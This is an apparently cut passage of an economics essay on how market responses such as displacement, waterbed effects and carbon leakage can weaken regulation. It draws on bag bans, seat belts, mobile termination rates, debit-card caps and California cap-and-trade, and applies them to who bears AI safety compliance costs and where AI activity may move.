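# How market responses can undo AI safety regulation

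## What a second-order market response is and how to measure one

Governments regulate AI safety to reduce the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, mostly by changing what companies may do or what it costs them to do it. The companies then adjust, as do their competitors, suppliers and customers. A second-order market response is a change in prices, products, location or ownership that firms or customers make because a rule has changed what is profitable. Some of these changes support the rule's aim. Others cause part of the activity, cost or risk to reappear where the rule does not apply, which is usually called displacement. Economists have measured displacement for decades in fields with much better data than AI, including carbon pricing, banking and road safety.

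A simple example is the bans that a number of Californian cities and counties introduced between 2008 and 2015 to stop food stores from handing out thin plastic bags at the checkout. In *Bag leakage*, the economist Rebecca Taylor (2019) found that the bans eliminated 40 million pounds of carryout bags, but that shoppers then bought 12 million more pounds of trash bags. Sales of small trash bags rose by 120%. Taylor estimates that households had been using 12 to 22% of carryout bags as bin liners, and when the free bags disappeared they bought replacements. The displacement rate, the share of a rule's direct reduction that reappears elsewhere, was 12 million out of 40 million pounds, or 30%.

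### Direct effects and responses

The 40 million pounds is the direct effect of the Californian bans, and the 12 million pounds is a response by customers. Suppliers responded too. In an earlier draft, *Bag "Leakage"* (2017), Taylor found that the price of small trash bags began to climb four months after a ban and ended up about 4% higher, as one would expect when demand jumps. Rivals can gain even if the regulated firm doesn't move anything, because when a rule makes one producer cut output, the price goes up and its competitors sell more.

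The regulated firm's own response often gets the attention, even when another response is far bigger. In 2015 Chicago banned plastic bags thinner than 2.25 mils (thousandths of an inch). Some retailers began giving away bags just over that limit, with about five times as much plastic in each. Homonoff, Kao and colleagues observed 24,002 shoppers in Chicago and its unregulated suburbs, and their research brief for the Cato Institute reports that 82% of the city's customers still took some kind of unregulated disposable bag during the ban. Only a little over 4% took a thick plastic one, and the rest took paper.

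Chicago then repealed the ban and put a seven-cent tax on every disposable bag, paper or plastic, thick or thin. The share of customers using one fell by 33 percentage points compared with the ban, although about a quarter of the tax's initial effect had worn off by the end of the study. The tax was milder than the ban, since anyone could still have a bag, but it left fewer close substitutes untaxed. Much displacement seems to depend on how similar the closest unregulated alternative is and how easy it is to switch to it.

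Measuring a second-order response requires an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Taylor's draft used data from 201 stores in seven Californian jurisdictions and compared sales at stores where a ban had begun with sales at stores where it had not begun yet. Trash bag sales in the two groups moved together before the bans and diverged as soon as the bans took effect, which makes it hard to attribute the change to anything else.

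A raw trend is much weaker evidence. California's statewide law of 2014 let stores sell thicker "reusable" plastic bags for a small fee, and the weight of discarded bags then rose from 157,385 tons to 231,072 tons, a 47% increase. The Los Angeles Times (2024) dates the later figure to 2021 and also reports a rise from 4.08 to 5.89 tons per thousand people, so population growth does not explain the increase. *Ban on Plastic Bags being Provided at Grocery Store Checkouts Takes Effect*, from Sen. Catherine Blakespear's office, dates the later figure to 2022 and uses it to justify the law that ended the thick-bag exception on 1 January 2026. Displacement into thick bags is a plausible explanation, but the 47% cannot be used to estimate a displacement rate, because the comparison has no control group and much else changed in those years, including a pandemic.

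### Avoidance, evasion and what lies between

The Chicago retailers avoided the ban legally, by changing what they did so that the ban no longer applied to them. Evasion, by contrast, means breaking a rule and hiding the breach. The distinction matters mostly because the two need different remedies. Inspections and fines can deter evasion, but avoidance will continue as long as it is profitable and the text of the rule stays the same. Regulatory arbitrage is a common form of avoidance in which a firm restructures an activity so that a lighter rule applies, while the economic substance stays much the same.

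Legal scholars use the word "avoision" for conduct near the line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the term to the EU's AI Act and sets three conditions: the conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its purpose, and save the firm money. One of the paper's historical examples is the response to EU regulation of genetically modified crops. Seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create seeds with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

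A company might try to place its product outside the AI Act's scope, inside one of its exemptions (such as those for open-source releases and scientific research), or in a category with lighter duties. Yew and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a firm could add a person who formally makes the decision on the system's advice, and then argue that its product is not an autonomous "AI system". The risk might hardly change, because people tend to rely too heavily on advice from machines. The paper cites estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% of development costs, while the heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Firms therefore have reason to shed as many duties as they can without breaking the law. Most of this is hypothesis. As of June 2025, Yew and colleagues had found little documented avoision of the Act, and they relied on precedents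 from other fields.

### The net-effect formula

A displacement rate like Taylor's covers one channel. Often there are at least two, and they compound. The cleanest treatment comes from climate economics, in Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2021), *Overlapping Climate Policies*, which *The Economic Journal* published in 2025. They consider a country that adopts its own climate measure, such as closing coal plants, while it also belongs to a carbon-pricing system that many countries share. The effect on total emissions is

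net change = (1 − L) × (1 − W) × local change

L is leakage, which measures how much of the local cut reappears in other places or other groups of firms while the system-wide price stays fixed. If the country burns less coal and imports more electricity, the extra emissions abroad count toward L. W is the waterbed effect, named after the way a waterbed rises in one spot when someone presses on another. It works through the shared price or cap. Because the country now needs fewer emission permits, permits get cheaper and firms throughout the system emit more.

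Suppose the local cut is 100 tonnes, with a leakage rate of L = 0.3 and a waterbed effect of W = 0.5. Leakage offsets 30 tonnes, leaving 70. The fall in the permit price then undoes half of the 70, so the net cut is 35 tonnes. Adding the two rates would overstate the displacement at 80%, for a net cut of 20 tonnes, because the waterbed effect applies only to what remains after leakage.

Perino and colleagues also derive where L comes from. For a rule that directly cuts output at home,

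L = k × s ÷ (s + d/r)

where k is the rivals' emissions per unit of output divided by the home firms', s is the rivals' market share, d is how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and r is how strongly rivals expand when it does. Take rivals with 20% of the market who are just as clean as the home firms (k = 1), and let a 1% price rise cut purchases by 0.5% and raise the rivals' supply by 5%. L is then 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or about 0.67. If the rivals have little spare capacity and can expand by only 1%, L drops to about 0.29. If they can expand easily but are twice as dirty, it doubles to 1.33, and the home country's cut of 100 raises total emissions by 33 before any waterbed effect. So small rivals can still cause a lot of leakage if they have capacity to spare and customers are unwilling to go without.

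W depends on how much the supply of permits falls when demand for them falls. Under a fixed cap, supply doesn't change, so W is 1 and a national measure does not reduce total emissions, however little leakage it has. A plain carbon tax has no cap, so W is 0. Most real systems fall between the two. AI rules have no tradable cap, so a waterbed effect would have to work through the price of something developers all use, most obviously computer chips. If a rule led some developers to buy less computing power, chips would get cheaper for everyone else. With chip production fixed in the short run, W for computing power could be close to 1, but this is an inference from the formula and nobody has measured it.

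L can also be negative, which means that activity elsewhere falls along with activity at home. German subsidies for wind and solar power are the standard example. They lowered the price of electricity, which also cut imports of gas- and coal-fired power, so L was about −0.5. With a waterbed effect of 0.21 in 2020, each 100 tonnes that Germany cut at home became roughly 119 across the system. A safety rule could also have a negative L, through imitation rather than price. Suppose the law makes a few large developers build a reliable test for some dangerous ability, and smaller firms that the law does not cover adopt the test because it now costs them almost nothing. If their risk falls by 20 for every 100 the rule removes directly, L is −0.2 and the total reduction is 120.

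L measures leakage at a fixed price, but in practice prices change. Perino and colleagues note that it is not always clear whether published leakage estimates include the price response. If an estimate does include it, multiplying by (1 − W) counts that response twice.

### When displaced activity changes its danger

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted, but AI risk has no comparable unit. The same model may be fairly safe at a company that tests it, monitors it for misuse and protects it from theft, and much less safe at one that does none of this. The displacement of activity can therefore differ widely from the displacement of risk, and the two can even have opposite signs.

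In a hypothetical example, a rule removes 100 units of a risky activity, each carrying one unit of risk, but 40 of them reappear in firms where each carries three units. The rule has removed 100 units of risk and 120 have come back, so total risk rises by 20, even though 60% of the activity is gone for good. At a displacement rate of 40%, the rule breaks even if the displaced activity becomes 2.5 times as risky as it was before. This risk ratio plays the same role as relative dirtiness (k) in the carbon formula, but engineers can measure a power plant's emissions, and nobody has a comparable way to measure the risk of AI models.

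The ratio can also be less than one. A customer who gives up a restricted model and settles for a weaker one may be able to do less harm with it. Bags again give a measured case. Papp and Oremus (2025), in *Plastic bag bans and fees reduce harmful bag litter on shorelines*, used records from 45,067 volunteer cleanups and compared American places with and without bag policies, before and after the policies began. Bags' share of the litter was 25 to 47% lower where a policy applied than it would otherwise have been, with no sign of a rebound in the first five years. Partial bans, which exempt thick bags, had the smallest and least certain effect. But as Papp and Oremus point out, even a ban that fails to reduce plastic use can reduce litter if the substitutes are less likely to blow away. (Bag litter was still growing everywhere. In Oremus's words to UDaily, in *Efficacy of plastic bag bans*,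 the policies are "just making it grow more slowly.")

How much displacement a bag ban causes depends on whether one counts bags, pounds of plastic or litter on a beach. For AI, one could measure the number of models, the computing power that goes into them, or expected harm. Expected harm is what matters, but it is the hardest of the three to observe.

### Kinds of AI rule, and the current laws

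Three kinds of rule recur in AI policy. Evaluation rules require someone to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Liability rules make a company pay for harm after it has happened. Licensing rules forbid an activity or a release until a government permits it. Firms can adjust to each in a different way. A developer facing an evaluation can try to improve the test score, one facing liability can change who holds the assets that a court could seize, and one facing a licensing rule can try to operate where no licence is needed.

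The laws in force or about to start in December 2026 lean towards disclosure and evaluation.

- The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which others can adapt to many tasks, to document them, and requires further testing, risk reduction and incident reporting for models it classes as carrying systemic risk.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.
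- New York's RAISE Act, as The Paypers describes it in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), will from January 2027 require safety frameworks and 72-hour incident reports from developers above a revenue threshold.
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.
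- At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, an arrangement that an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls de facto licensing.

A covered developer is a developer that one of these laws applies to. Everyone else, including its competitors abroad, is not covered by that law.

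### A standard argument against any rule

Predictions of displacement deserve some suspicion, because opponents have made them about many kinds of reform. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), excerpted in the blog post *Reactionary rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman described three objections: that a reform will have no noticeable effect on the problem (futility), that it will make the problem worse (perversity), and that it will endanger some earlier achievement (jeopardy). According to an essay in the New York Review of Books, Hirschman considered such objections "stupefying, mechanical, hyperbolic, and often wrong."

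The first two can be expressed in terms of the formula. Futility means that L or W is close to 1. Perversity means that L is above 1, or that the displaced activity is so much more dangerous that it adds more risk than the rule removes. These are claims about magnitudes, so someone who makes them about an AI rule should do more than show that firms will respond somehow. They should give an estimate, or at least a reason to think that rivals can expand and customers will follow them.

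The best-known futility argument in the economics of regulation concerns cars. From 1966 the US government required seat belts and other safety devices in new vehicles, and engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths at all, which in the terms used here is a displacement rate of about 100%. In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman says that drivers who were less likely to be hurt in a crash drove more recklessly, so there were more accidents but each did less harm. The 1975 article also found signs that additional pedestrian deaths offset some of the lives saved inside cars.

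Later researchers mostly found much less offsetting behaviour than Peltzman had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, saw some riskier driving in the historical data, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. But Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down*, judged the offset large enough to matter, though their estimates were imprecise. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, published by Brookings, reports that most earlier tests found some offsetting behaviour, but adds that they relied on aggregate data, which are a poor guide to what individual drivers do.

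The evidence on seat belt laws is firmer. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use from every US jurisdiction and found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, but by significantly less than the federal road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant support for reckless driving as the explanation for the gap. A 2023 reassessment by Anderson and colleagues associates the stricter kind of belt law with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. FORRT's entry on the Cohen and Einav study records this reassessment as a successful replication.

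Drivers do sometimes respond as Peltzman said. A 2010 study of NASCAR races by Pope and Tollison, cited in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, found that compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while the number of accidents per race went up. The response was real, but the drivers were still far better off. On balance, the evidence from ordinary roads also suggests that the response falls well short of cancelling the safety benefit. Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but stands by its underlying idea that a rule stops people from doing what they wanted to do without removing the wish to do it. Peltzman says the critics accept this idea and dispute only how large the response is in each case.

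## Price rules: when firms recover lost revenue from other customers

Governments usually cap a price to make something cheaper for the people who pay it. But many firms earn money from one customer in several ways, and when a cap reduces one kind of income, the firm may charge more for something else. Economists call this a waterbed effect too, although it works through a firm's own prices rather than through shared emission permits. AI safety rules rarely cap prices, but they do raise developers' costs, and much the same reasoning applies to who ends up paying them.

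### Why a cap on one price can raise another

The standard case is mobile telephony. When someone calls a mobile phone from a landline, the landline company pays the mobile operator a termination rate, a per-minute charge for delivering the call. In most of the world, the caller bears this cost and the owner of the mobile phone pays nothing. But the owner chose the operator, so the caller cannot choose a cheaper one. Genakos and Valletti (2009), in *Testing the "Waterbed" Effect in Mobile Telephony*, explain that each operator therefore has a monopoly over calls to its own subscribers and will set a high termination rate, however hard it competes for those subscribers.

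That competition determines where the money goes. Suppose it costs 300 euros a year to serve a subscriber, whose incoming calls bring in 100 euros. The operator can then afford to charge the subscriber only 200 euros, and will have to if its rivals compete hard enough. If a regulator cuts the termination rate so that incoming calls bring in 60 euros, each subscriber is worth 40 euros less to the operator, and the subscription rises to 240 euros. Mobile subscribers end up paying what landline callers save.

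With weaker competition the subscription rises by less. In Genakos and Valletti's model, operators of equal size add the following share of the lost termination revenue to the subscriber's bill:

pass-through = (1 − a)² ÷ ((1 − a)² + a × u)

Here a is the share of the population that subscribes to each operator, and u is the share that has no mobile phone. If u is 20% and four operators split the remaining 80% equally, the pass-through is 94%. With two operators it is 82%, and with only one it is 20%. A monopolist keeps most of any extra termination revenue as profit, so it has little discount to withdraw when that revenue disappears. The number of people without a phone matters because a higher price makes some subscribers give up their phones, which discourages operators from raising prices. If everyone has a phone and at least two operators compete, the pass-through is 100%.

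### Mobile bills before and after 2006

Termination rates and retail prices were both falling, so price trends alone would not show the effect. Genakos and Valletti compared countries that introduced regulation with countries that had not, using quarterly data from more than twenty countries for 2002 to 2006. Regulation cut termination rates by about 10% and left retail prices about 5% higher than they would have been without it, with estimates ranging from 2 to 15%. A 5% increase comes to roughly 25 euros a year per subscriber. Operators' profit margins also fell, so they did not recover all the lost revenue. As the model implies, the effect was strongest where competition was intense and most people already had a phone.

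The operator Vodafone funded this research, and in 2008 it cited a draft to the European Commission and argued that further cuts would leave the EU with almost 40 million fewer mobile users. Regulators kept cutting anyway. In France, the cap for the two largest operators fell from 14.94 cents a minute in 2004 to 2 cents in 2011.

In 2015, Genakos and Valletti repeated the analysis for 27 countries, with data up to the end of 2011, in *Evaluating a Decade of Mobile Termination Rate Regulation*. On average, the waterbed effect had disappeared. Their estimate implies that a 10% cut in termination rates raised bills by less than 1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no sign that the cuts had lowered operators' profits, but the profit data were noisy and operators may have been reducing costs at the same time.

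Their explanation is that more of the calls to mobile phones were now coming from other mobile networks. In 2005, people in the UK made 15.7 billion minutes of calls from landlines to mobiles, about the same as between different mobile networks. By 2012, landline calls to mobiles had fallen to 9.4 billion minutes, while calls between mobile networks had grown to 43 billion. When a call goes from one mobile network to another, one operator's termination revenue is another operator's cost, so a lower rate takes no money from the mobile industry as a whole. It can even increase competition, because an operator that attracts a rival's customers pays less for their calls to people still on the rival's network.

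To test this, Genakos and Valletti divided the countries by how much of their telephone traffic was mobile when regulation began. In the low-traffic group, a 10% cut still raised bills by about 3% over the whole decade. In the high-traffic group, it had no significant effect. This fits the explanation well but is not conclusive, because dividing the countries by whether they started regulating before or after early 2006 gives almost identical estimates. Some other change around that time might account for part of the difference.

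### Debit cards and credit cards

Two US reforms took effect within a few years of each other and applied to many of the same banks, but had very different results. When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays the customer's bank an interchange fee and generally passes the cost on to the shop. In 2009 the fee averaged about 43 cents. Under the Durbin Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve capped the fee from October 2011 at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, or about 23 cents on a $40 purchase. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets were exempt.

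Manuszak and Wozniak (2017), in *The Impact of Price Controls in Two-sided Markets*, compared capped banks with exempt ones, and current accounts (which come with debit cards) with savings accounts (which usually don't). They estimate that without the cap, 65% of the capped banks' non-interest current accounts would have had no monthly fee, compared with the actual figure of 30%. Monthly fees on these accounts rose by an average of $1.34, or 20%, enough to replace the revenue lost on five $40 purchases a month. The minimum balance needed to avoid the fee rose by more than $400. Free accounts were already becoming scarcer two quarters before the cap took effect.

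Many exempt banks raised their prices too, even though they had lost no interchange revenue. Their large competitors had become more expensive, so the exempt banks could charge more without losing customers. Manuszak and Wozniak estimate that the share of free accounts would fall by 15.5 percentage points among exempt banks that faced only capped competitors, compared with 35.2 points at the capped banks. Because exempt banks also raised prices, treating them as an unaffected control group lowers the estimate for the capped banks to about 26 points.

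Estimates of how much the banks recovered have come down. *The Salience Theory of Consumer Financial Regulation* (Sarin 2018) estimates that they recovered nearly 60% of the lost interchange revenue. Mukharlyamov and Sarin (2019) put the losses at $5.5 billion a year and the share passed on to account holders at 42%. Retailers passed on at most 28% of what they saved. Bank customers therefore paid more for their accounts and got little back through lower retail prices.

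Although the cap was meant to help merchants, it raised costs for those that sold cheap items, because the card networks stopped charging lower fees on small purchases and charged the maximum on all of them. Sarin reports that Redbox, which rented out films from vending machines, raised its prices by 20%. Banks also had a reason to steer customers towards credit cards, whose interchange fees the cap did not cover. Mukharlyamov and Sarin (2022), in *Price Regulation in Two-Sided Markets*, think this shift probably reduced merchants' savings and may have wiped them out.

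The CARD Act of 2009 limited credit card penalty fees, such as late fees, and restricted sudden increases in interest rates. The industry warned that it would have to charge everyone more interest and lend less. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 160 million credit card accounts, using small business cards, which the Act did not cover, as the comparison group. The limits on fees reduced borrowing costs by 1.6% of the average daily balance, and by more than 5.3% for people with low credit scores. The study found no offsetting rise in interest charges and no fall in lending, and estimated that consumers saved $11.9 billion a year.

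Some research suggests there was an offset. Sarin cites the economist Scott Nelson, who found that the restrictions on repricing raised initial interest rates on average but still left borrowers better off. Other work found that banks closed more accounts after the Federal Reserve proposed similar rules in May 2008, a year before the Act passed. A study that starts with the Act would miss that response. But the economy was also in recession in 2008, and banks close accounts in recessions regardless of the rules. On the evidence so far, the offset was probably small compared with the savings.

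### Visibility and competition

Banks recovered much of the lost money in one case and little in the other, which Sarin attributes to a combination of how visible the price is and how strong competition is. Suppose a bank spends $100 a year on each account. It advertises a fee of $90 and charges careless customers another $20 for overdrafts, which they don't think about when they choose a bank. If half the customers are careless, the bank takes in an average of $100 per account and makes no profit. When a regulator bans the overdraft charge, the bank has to raise its advertised fee to $100 or lose money. Careful customers no longer get a discount at the expense of careless ones, but the average price stays the same.

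If the bank has some market power, it can advertise a fee of $105. With the overdraft charge, careless customers pay $125 and the bank makes an average profit of $15 per account. After the ban, it can leave the fee at $105 and still make $5. Raising the fee would drive customers away, because they look at that price. In Sarin's example, the bank absorbs the entire loss and careless customers save $20. A cap has less effect on a price that customers already take into account, because they care about the total. The bank can lower that price and raise another by the same amount without losing customers.

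On this basis, Sarin argues that the CARD Act saved credit card customers money because they largely ignored penalty fees and the card companies had profits to lose. Shops were well aware of the interchange fees they paid, and the Durbin Amendment pushed those fees below what Sarin takes to be the banks' costs, so banks looked for the money elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues also consider their results consistent with low visibility and limited competition.

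The telephone case supports the claim about competition. Genakos and Valletti found that capping termination rates raised mobile subscribers' bills more in more competitive markets. This fits Sarin's example, in which only the bank without profits has to raise its fee. The case also shows that invisibility alone doesn't prevent an offset. Termination rates were almost invisible to subscribers, who never paid them, but capping them still raised subscribers' bills in the early years.

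The telephone case also raises a problem for Sarin's distinction between the two reforms. The account fee depends on what account holders notice. Shops saw the interchange fees, but account holders were no more aware of them than mobile subscribers were of termination rates. The capped price was therefore hidden from account holders in both US reforms, so visibility cannot explain much of the difference between them. Competition may explain some of it, but Sarin also notes that people receive many more offers of new credit cards than of new bank accounts, which would suggest stronger competition, and hence more offset, in the credit card market. A simpler reason may be that penalty fees were far above cost, so card companies could lose some of that income and still want the customer, whereas a current account without interchange revenue might not have covered its costs.

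Whether the telephone effect disappears depends on whether the capped payment came from outside the industry, a factor separate from both visibility and competition. Landline companies' payments were income for the mobile operators as a group, but payments between mobile operators only moved money within the group, so capping them left the group with no lost revenue to recover.

Visibility seems to affect which price a firm raises. Several large banks first planned to recover their Durbin losses with a $5 monthly charge for using a debit card. They dropped the plan after more than 200,000 people signed a petition against it and account closures at Bank of America rose by over 20% from the year before. Higher minimum balances and fewer free accounts drew much less backlash. Concern about reputation can also stop a firm from recovering revenue at all. When a 2010 rule barred banks from charging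 overdraft fees on card purchases and cash withdrawals unless the customer had opted in, some of the largest banks went further than the rule required. Executives at two of them told Sarin they were worried about bad publicity and lawsuits.

### Who would pay for AI compliance

In the telephone model, a euro of extra cost per subscriber raises the bill by as much as a euro of lost revenue per subscriber. The same should hold for an AI developer whose compliance costs grow with the number of users, for example because it has to check users' ages or have staff review suspicious conversations. If its competitors face the same cost, the developer will probably pass most of it on to customers through higher prices.

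Many duties in current AI laws impose fixed costs. A developer has to write a safety framework or undergo an annual audit whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost does not change the profit on one more subscription, so a developer that already charges the most profitable price has no reason to raise it. Its investors bear the cost, at least at first. Fixed costs can still raise prices later if they leave fewer companies in the market. They also burden smaller companies more. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. That is $1 per subscriber for a company with 50 million paying subscribers and $100 per subscriber for one with 500,000. Subscribers are unlikely to pay an extra $100 if a larger competitor adds only $1.

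If a developer wants to pass a cost on to individual subscribers, the debit card episode suggests that it will try to keep the advertised monthly price the same. It could instead tighten usage limits or answer more requests with a smaller, cheaper model. Users of free versions are in a similar position to mobile subscribers in 2002, because the developer serves them to earn other income, perhaps from advertising or later upgrades. If a rule reduced that income, the developer would have less reason to attract free users, and the free version would probably get worse. This would be a waterbed effect in the original sense, caused by a limit on revenue rather than a compliance cost.

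Business users who pay by the amount of computation they use are more likely to notice a price increase, because they see the unit price, and many can compare several suppliers. How much of a cost they bear depends on whether those suppliers face it too. If a developer that the law does not cover offers a good model, a covered developer that raises its price will lose customers, and its investors will have to absorb more of the cost. But uncovered firms don't always undercut their competitors. When the covered banks raised prices, the exempt banks raised theirs too, though by less. An AI developer with plenty of spare computing capacity and an ambition to grow might hold its price down, while one already short of chips would have little reason to.

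A developer can also keep its prices and profits unchanged and pay for the required work out of its voluntary safety research budget. This outcome should worry a safety regulator most. The telephone and debit card rules were supposed to save people money, so a price rise elsewhere directly offset their benefit. An AI safety rule is supposed to reduce harm, so it has still worked if subscribers pay another dollar a month for a safer model. The cost becomes a safety problem when it displaces useful voluntary work or leads customers to switch to a more dangerous product.

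No one seems to have published a measurement of how AI developers divide their compliance costs among these groups. Measuring this would be difficult for the same reasons as in the older cases. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly, so a developer could pass on its entire compliance cost and still charge less than the year before, just as mobile bills fell despite the waterbed effect. Researchers would need to compare developers covered by a law with those that are not, account for the uncovered developers changing their prices in response, and start collecting data well before the law takes effect. They would also have to record usage limits and the quality of free versions, since a study of subscription prices alone would miss the AI equivalent of a higher minimum balance.

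Until then, most claims about who will pay will probably come from the companies themselves. Sarin (2019), in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, argues that banks will always discourage regulation by promising to pass on its costs, and that regulators should not give these warnings too much weight. The banks' warnings were largely right about the Durbin Amendment but largely wrong about the CARD Act. A developer that predicts higher prices should at least be able to say how much of its compliance cost rises with each additional user, and which competitors will face the same cost.

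## Moving activity to places with weaker rules

Many competitors escape a rule's costs because they operate elsewhere. A government's rules mostly apply only within its borders, but goods, electricity, money and software cross borders easily, so activity can move abroad. Economists have studied this leakage most closely in climate policy, where one country may put a high price on carbon dioxide while its neighbour charges nothing.

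Leakage happens in three ways. In relocation, a company moves production from a regulated plant to one elsewhere. In rival expansion, the regulated company stays where it is, but its costs rise and competitors elsewhere take some of its sales. In resource shuffling, a company that supplies several markets sends its compliant output to the regulated one and the rest to the others. Suppose a cement company has one clean kiln and one dirty kiln, and the dirty one supplies a country that begins to regulate the emissions from making the cement it buys. The company can swap the two kilns' customers. The regulated country then gets clean cement, but total emissions are the same as before, plus those from some extra freight.

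### Do companies move their emissions?

In January 2013, California began to limit industrial greenhouse gas emissions through cap-and-trade. Under this system, companies need a permit for every tonne they emit, and they can buy and sell a limited supply of permits. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) studied 2,806 US industrial plants owned by 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. Companies that found it hard to raise outside money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to plants in other states. They also raised emissions at their plants in other states by 29% relative to plants whose owners had no Californian operations. Companies with easy access to money neither cut emissions in California nor shifted them to other states.

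Access to money matters because a company that can borrow cheaply will run every plant that earns a profit, and a Californian refinery may still earn one after buying its permits. A company short of money has to choose between plants, and the price of permits can lead it to favor a Texan refinery over the Californian one even if both are still profitable. The cost did not have to be large; Bartram and colleagues put it at the equivalent of a 9% rise in these companies' tax bills. They add in the journal version that the output went to similar plants with spare capacity.

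The total emissions of the constrained companies rose by as much as 21%. For every 100 tonnes it had emitted in total, a company with a fifth of its emissions in California, for example, would cut 6.6 tonnes there and add 23.2 elsewhere. The increase is more than three times the cut, which is hard to explain by relocation alone unless the other plants were much dirtier, so some of it may have had another cause.

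The European evidence points the other way. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) tracked where 1,122 multinationals, 261 of them covered by the EU's carbon market, produced their emissions between 2007 and 2014. Multinationals should find relocation easiest because they already have plants in several places, but the study found no shift of emissions out of Europe, even to countries with lax climate policies. Nor did it find one within energy-intensive companies. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage.

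The two results are compatible. A Californian oil company can use an idle refinery in Louisiana without crossing a national border, while a European manufacturer that moves production to Asia may face freight costs and tariffs. The European study also reports an overall effect, which could hide a response by a minority of companies that are short of money.

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of carbon markets around the world. In the 25 modelling studies that gave comparable figures, predicted leakage averaged 27%, but the estimates ranged from −8% to 90%. Studies that measured what happened after a carbon market began gave a more mixed picture:

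| What the studies measured | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions moved within a company | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment moved elsewhere | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

The rows measure different things, so their sizes cannot be compared, and none of them is a displacement rate. Only the investment effect is clearly different from zero. The result for goods trade is the best evidence on whether rivals expanded, and it suggests that foreign competitors gained little. But most of those studies cover years when the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, so they tested a fairly weak rule.

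China's regional pilot carbon markets charged only about $5 a tonne on average, but companies still directed investment to regions and countries without a carbon market. In France and Germany, the effect was stronger in industries that can move easily or need less capital. Leakage can also be negative. Companies regulated in Tokyo and the neighbouring prefecture of Saitama cut emissions at their unregulated sites too.

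The investment result is probably the most relevant to AI. A company rarely abandons a working factory because of a modest new cost, but that cost can affect where it builds the next one. AI developers are adding computing capacity quickly, so they make this choice often. A study that counted only office and data centre closures after a safety law would probably find no effect, even if the law had changed where developers built new ones.

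### Resource shuffling in California's electricity market

California imports about a third of its electricity. If the state had required emission permits only from its own power plants, utilities could have avoided the cost by importing more. The state therefore made importers buy permits too. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the electricity sector* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl, 2019) explains how importers could still get around the rule.

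One method is to rearrange contracts. The owner of a dam in Washington State that used to supply local homes signs a contract to sell its power to California, and a coal plant supplies the local homes instead. California's imports are now cleaner on paper, but every power plant runs as before.

The other method is to buy power on the open market and leave its source unstated. Nobody can trace electricity through a grid, so when an importer doesn't state the source, the regulator assumes emissions of 0.428 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, about what a fairly clean gas plant produces. Coal power typically emits around twice as much, so an importer of coal power can roughly halve its permit bill this way. In 2016, about 40% of California's imported electricity had no stated source.

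California law bans shuffling, meaning "any plan, scheme, or artifice" to substitute cleaner deliveries for dirtier ones in order to reduce an importer's obligations. But the regulator published a list of transactions it would not treat as shuffling. The list was controversial because it is hard to foresee every way of breaking the ban.

Lo Prete and colleagues compared power plants in the western United States over the four years before and the four years after the programme began. They estimate that it reduced generation from California's efficient gas plants by 14% and raised coal-fired generation elsewhere in the West by about 4%. The coal increase is a smaller percentage, but coal is dirtier and the region is larger, so the leakage rate comes to about 70%. This figure includes any ordinary growth in imports, so shuffling may account for only part of it. Enforcement seems to matter a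 great deal. One model made before the programme started predicted leakage of 85%, mostly from shuffling, while another predicted only 9% if the state covered imports and prevented shuffling.

A group of northeastern states runs a carbon market that covers only power plants inside the region and doesn't charge for imported electricity. In theory, this leaves it more exposed to leakage than California's system. But in research that Lo Prete and colleagues cite, coal generation fell inside the region, gas generation rose outside it, and total emissions went down because the plants that picked up the displaced generation happened to be cleaner.

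### Strict state rules under a national average

Leakage can also arise between two levels of government. In the 2000s, fourteen US states pledged to limit greenhouse gas emissions per mile from new cars. Federal law already set a fuel economy standard, but it applied to the average of all the cars a manufacturer sold nationwide.

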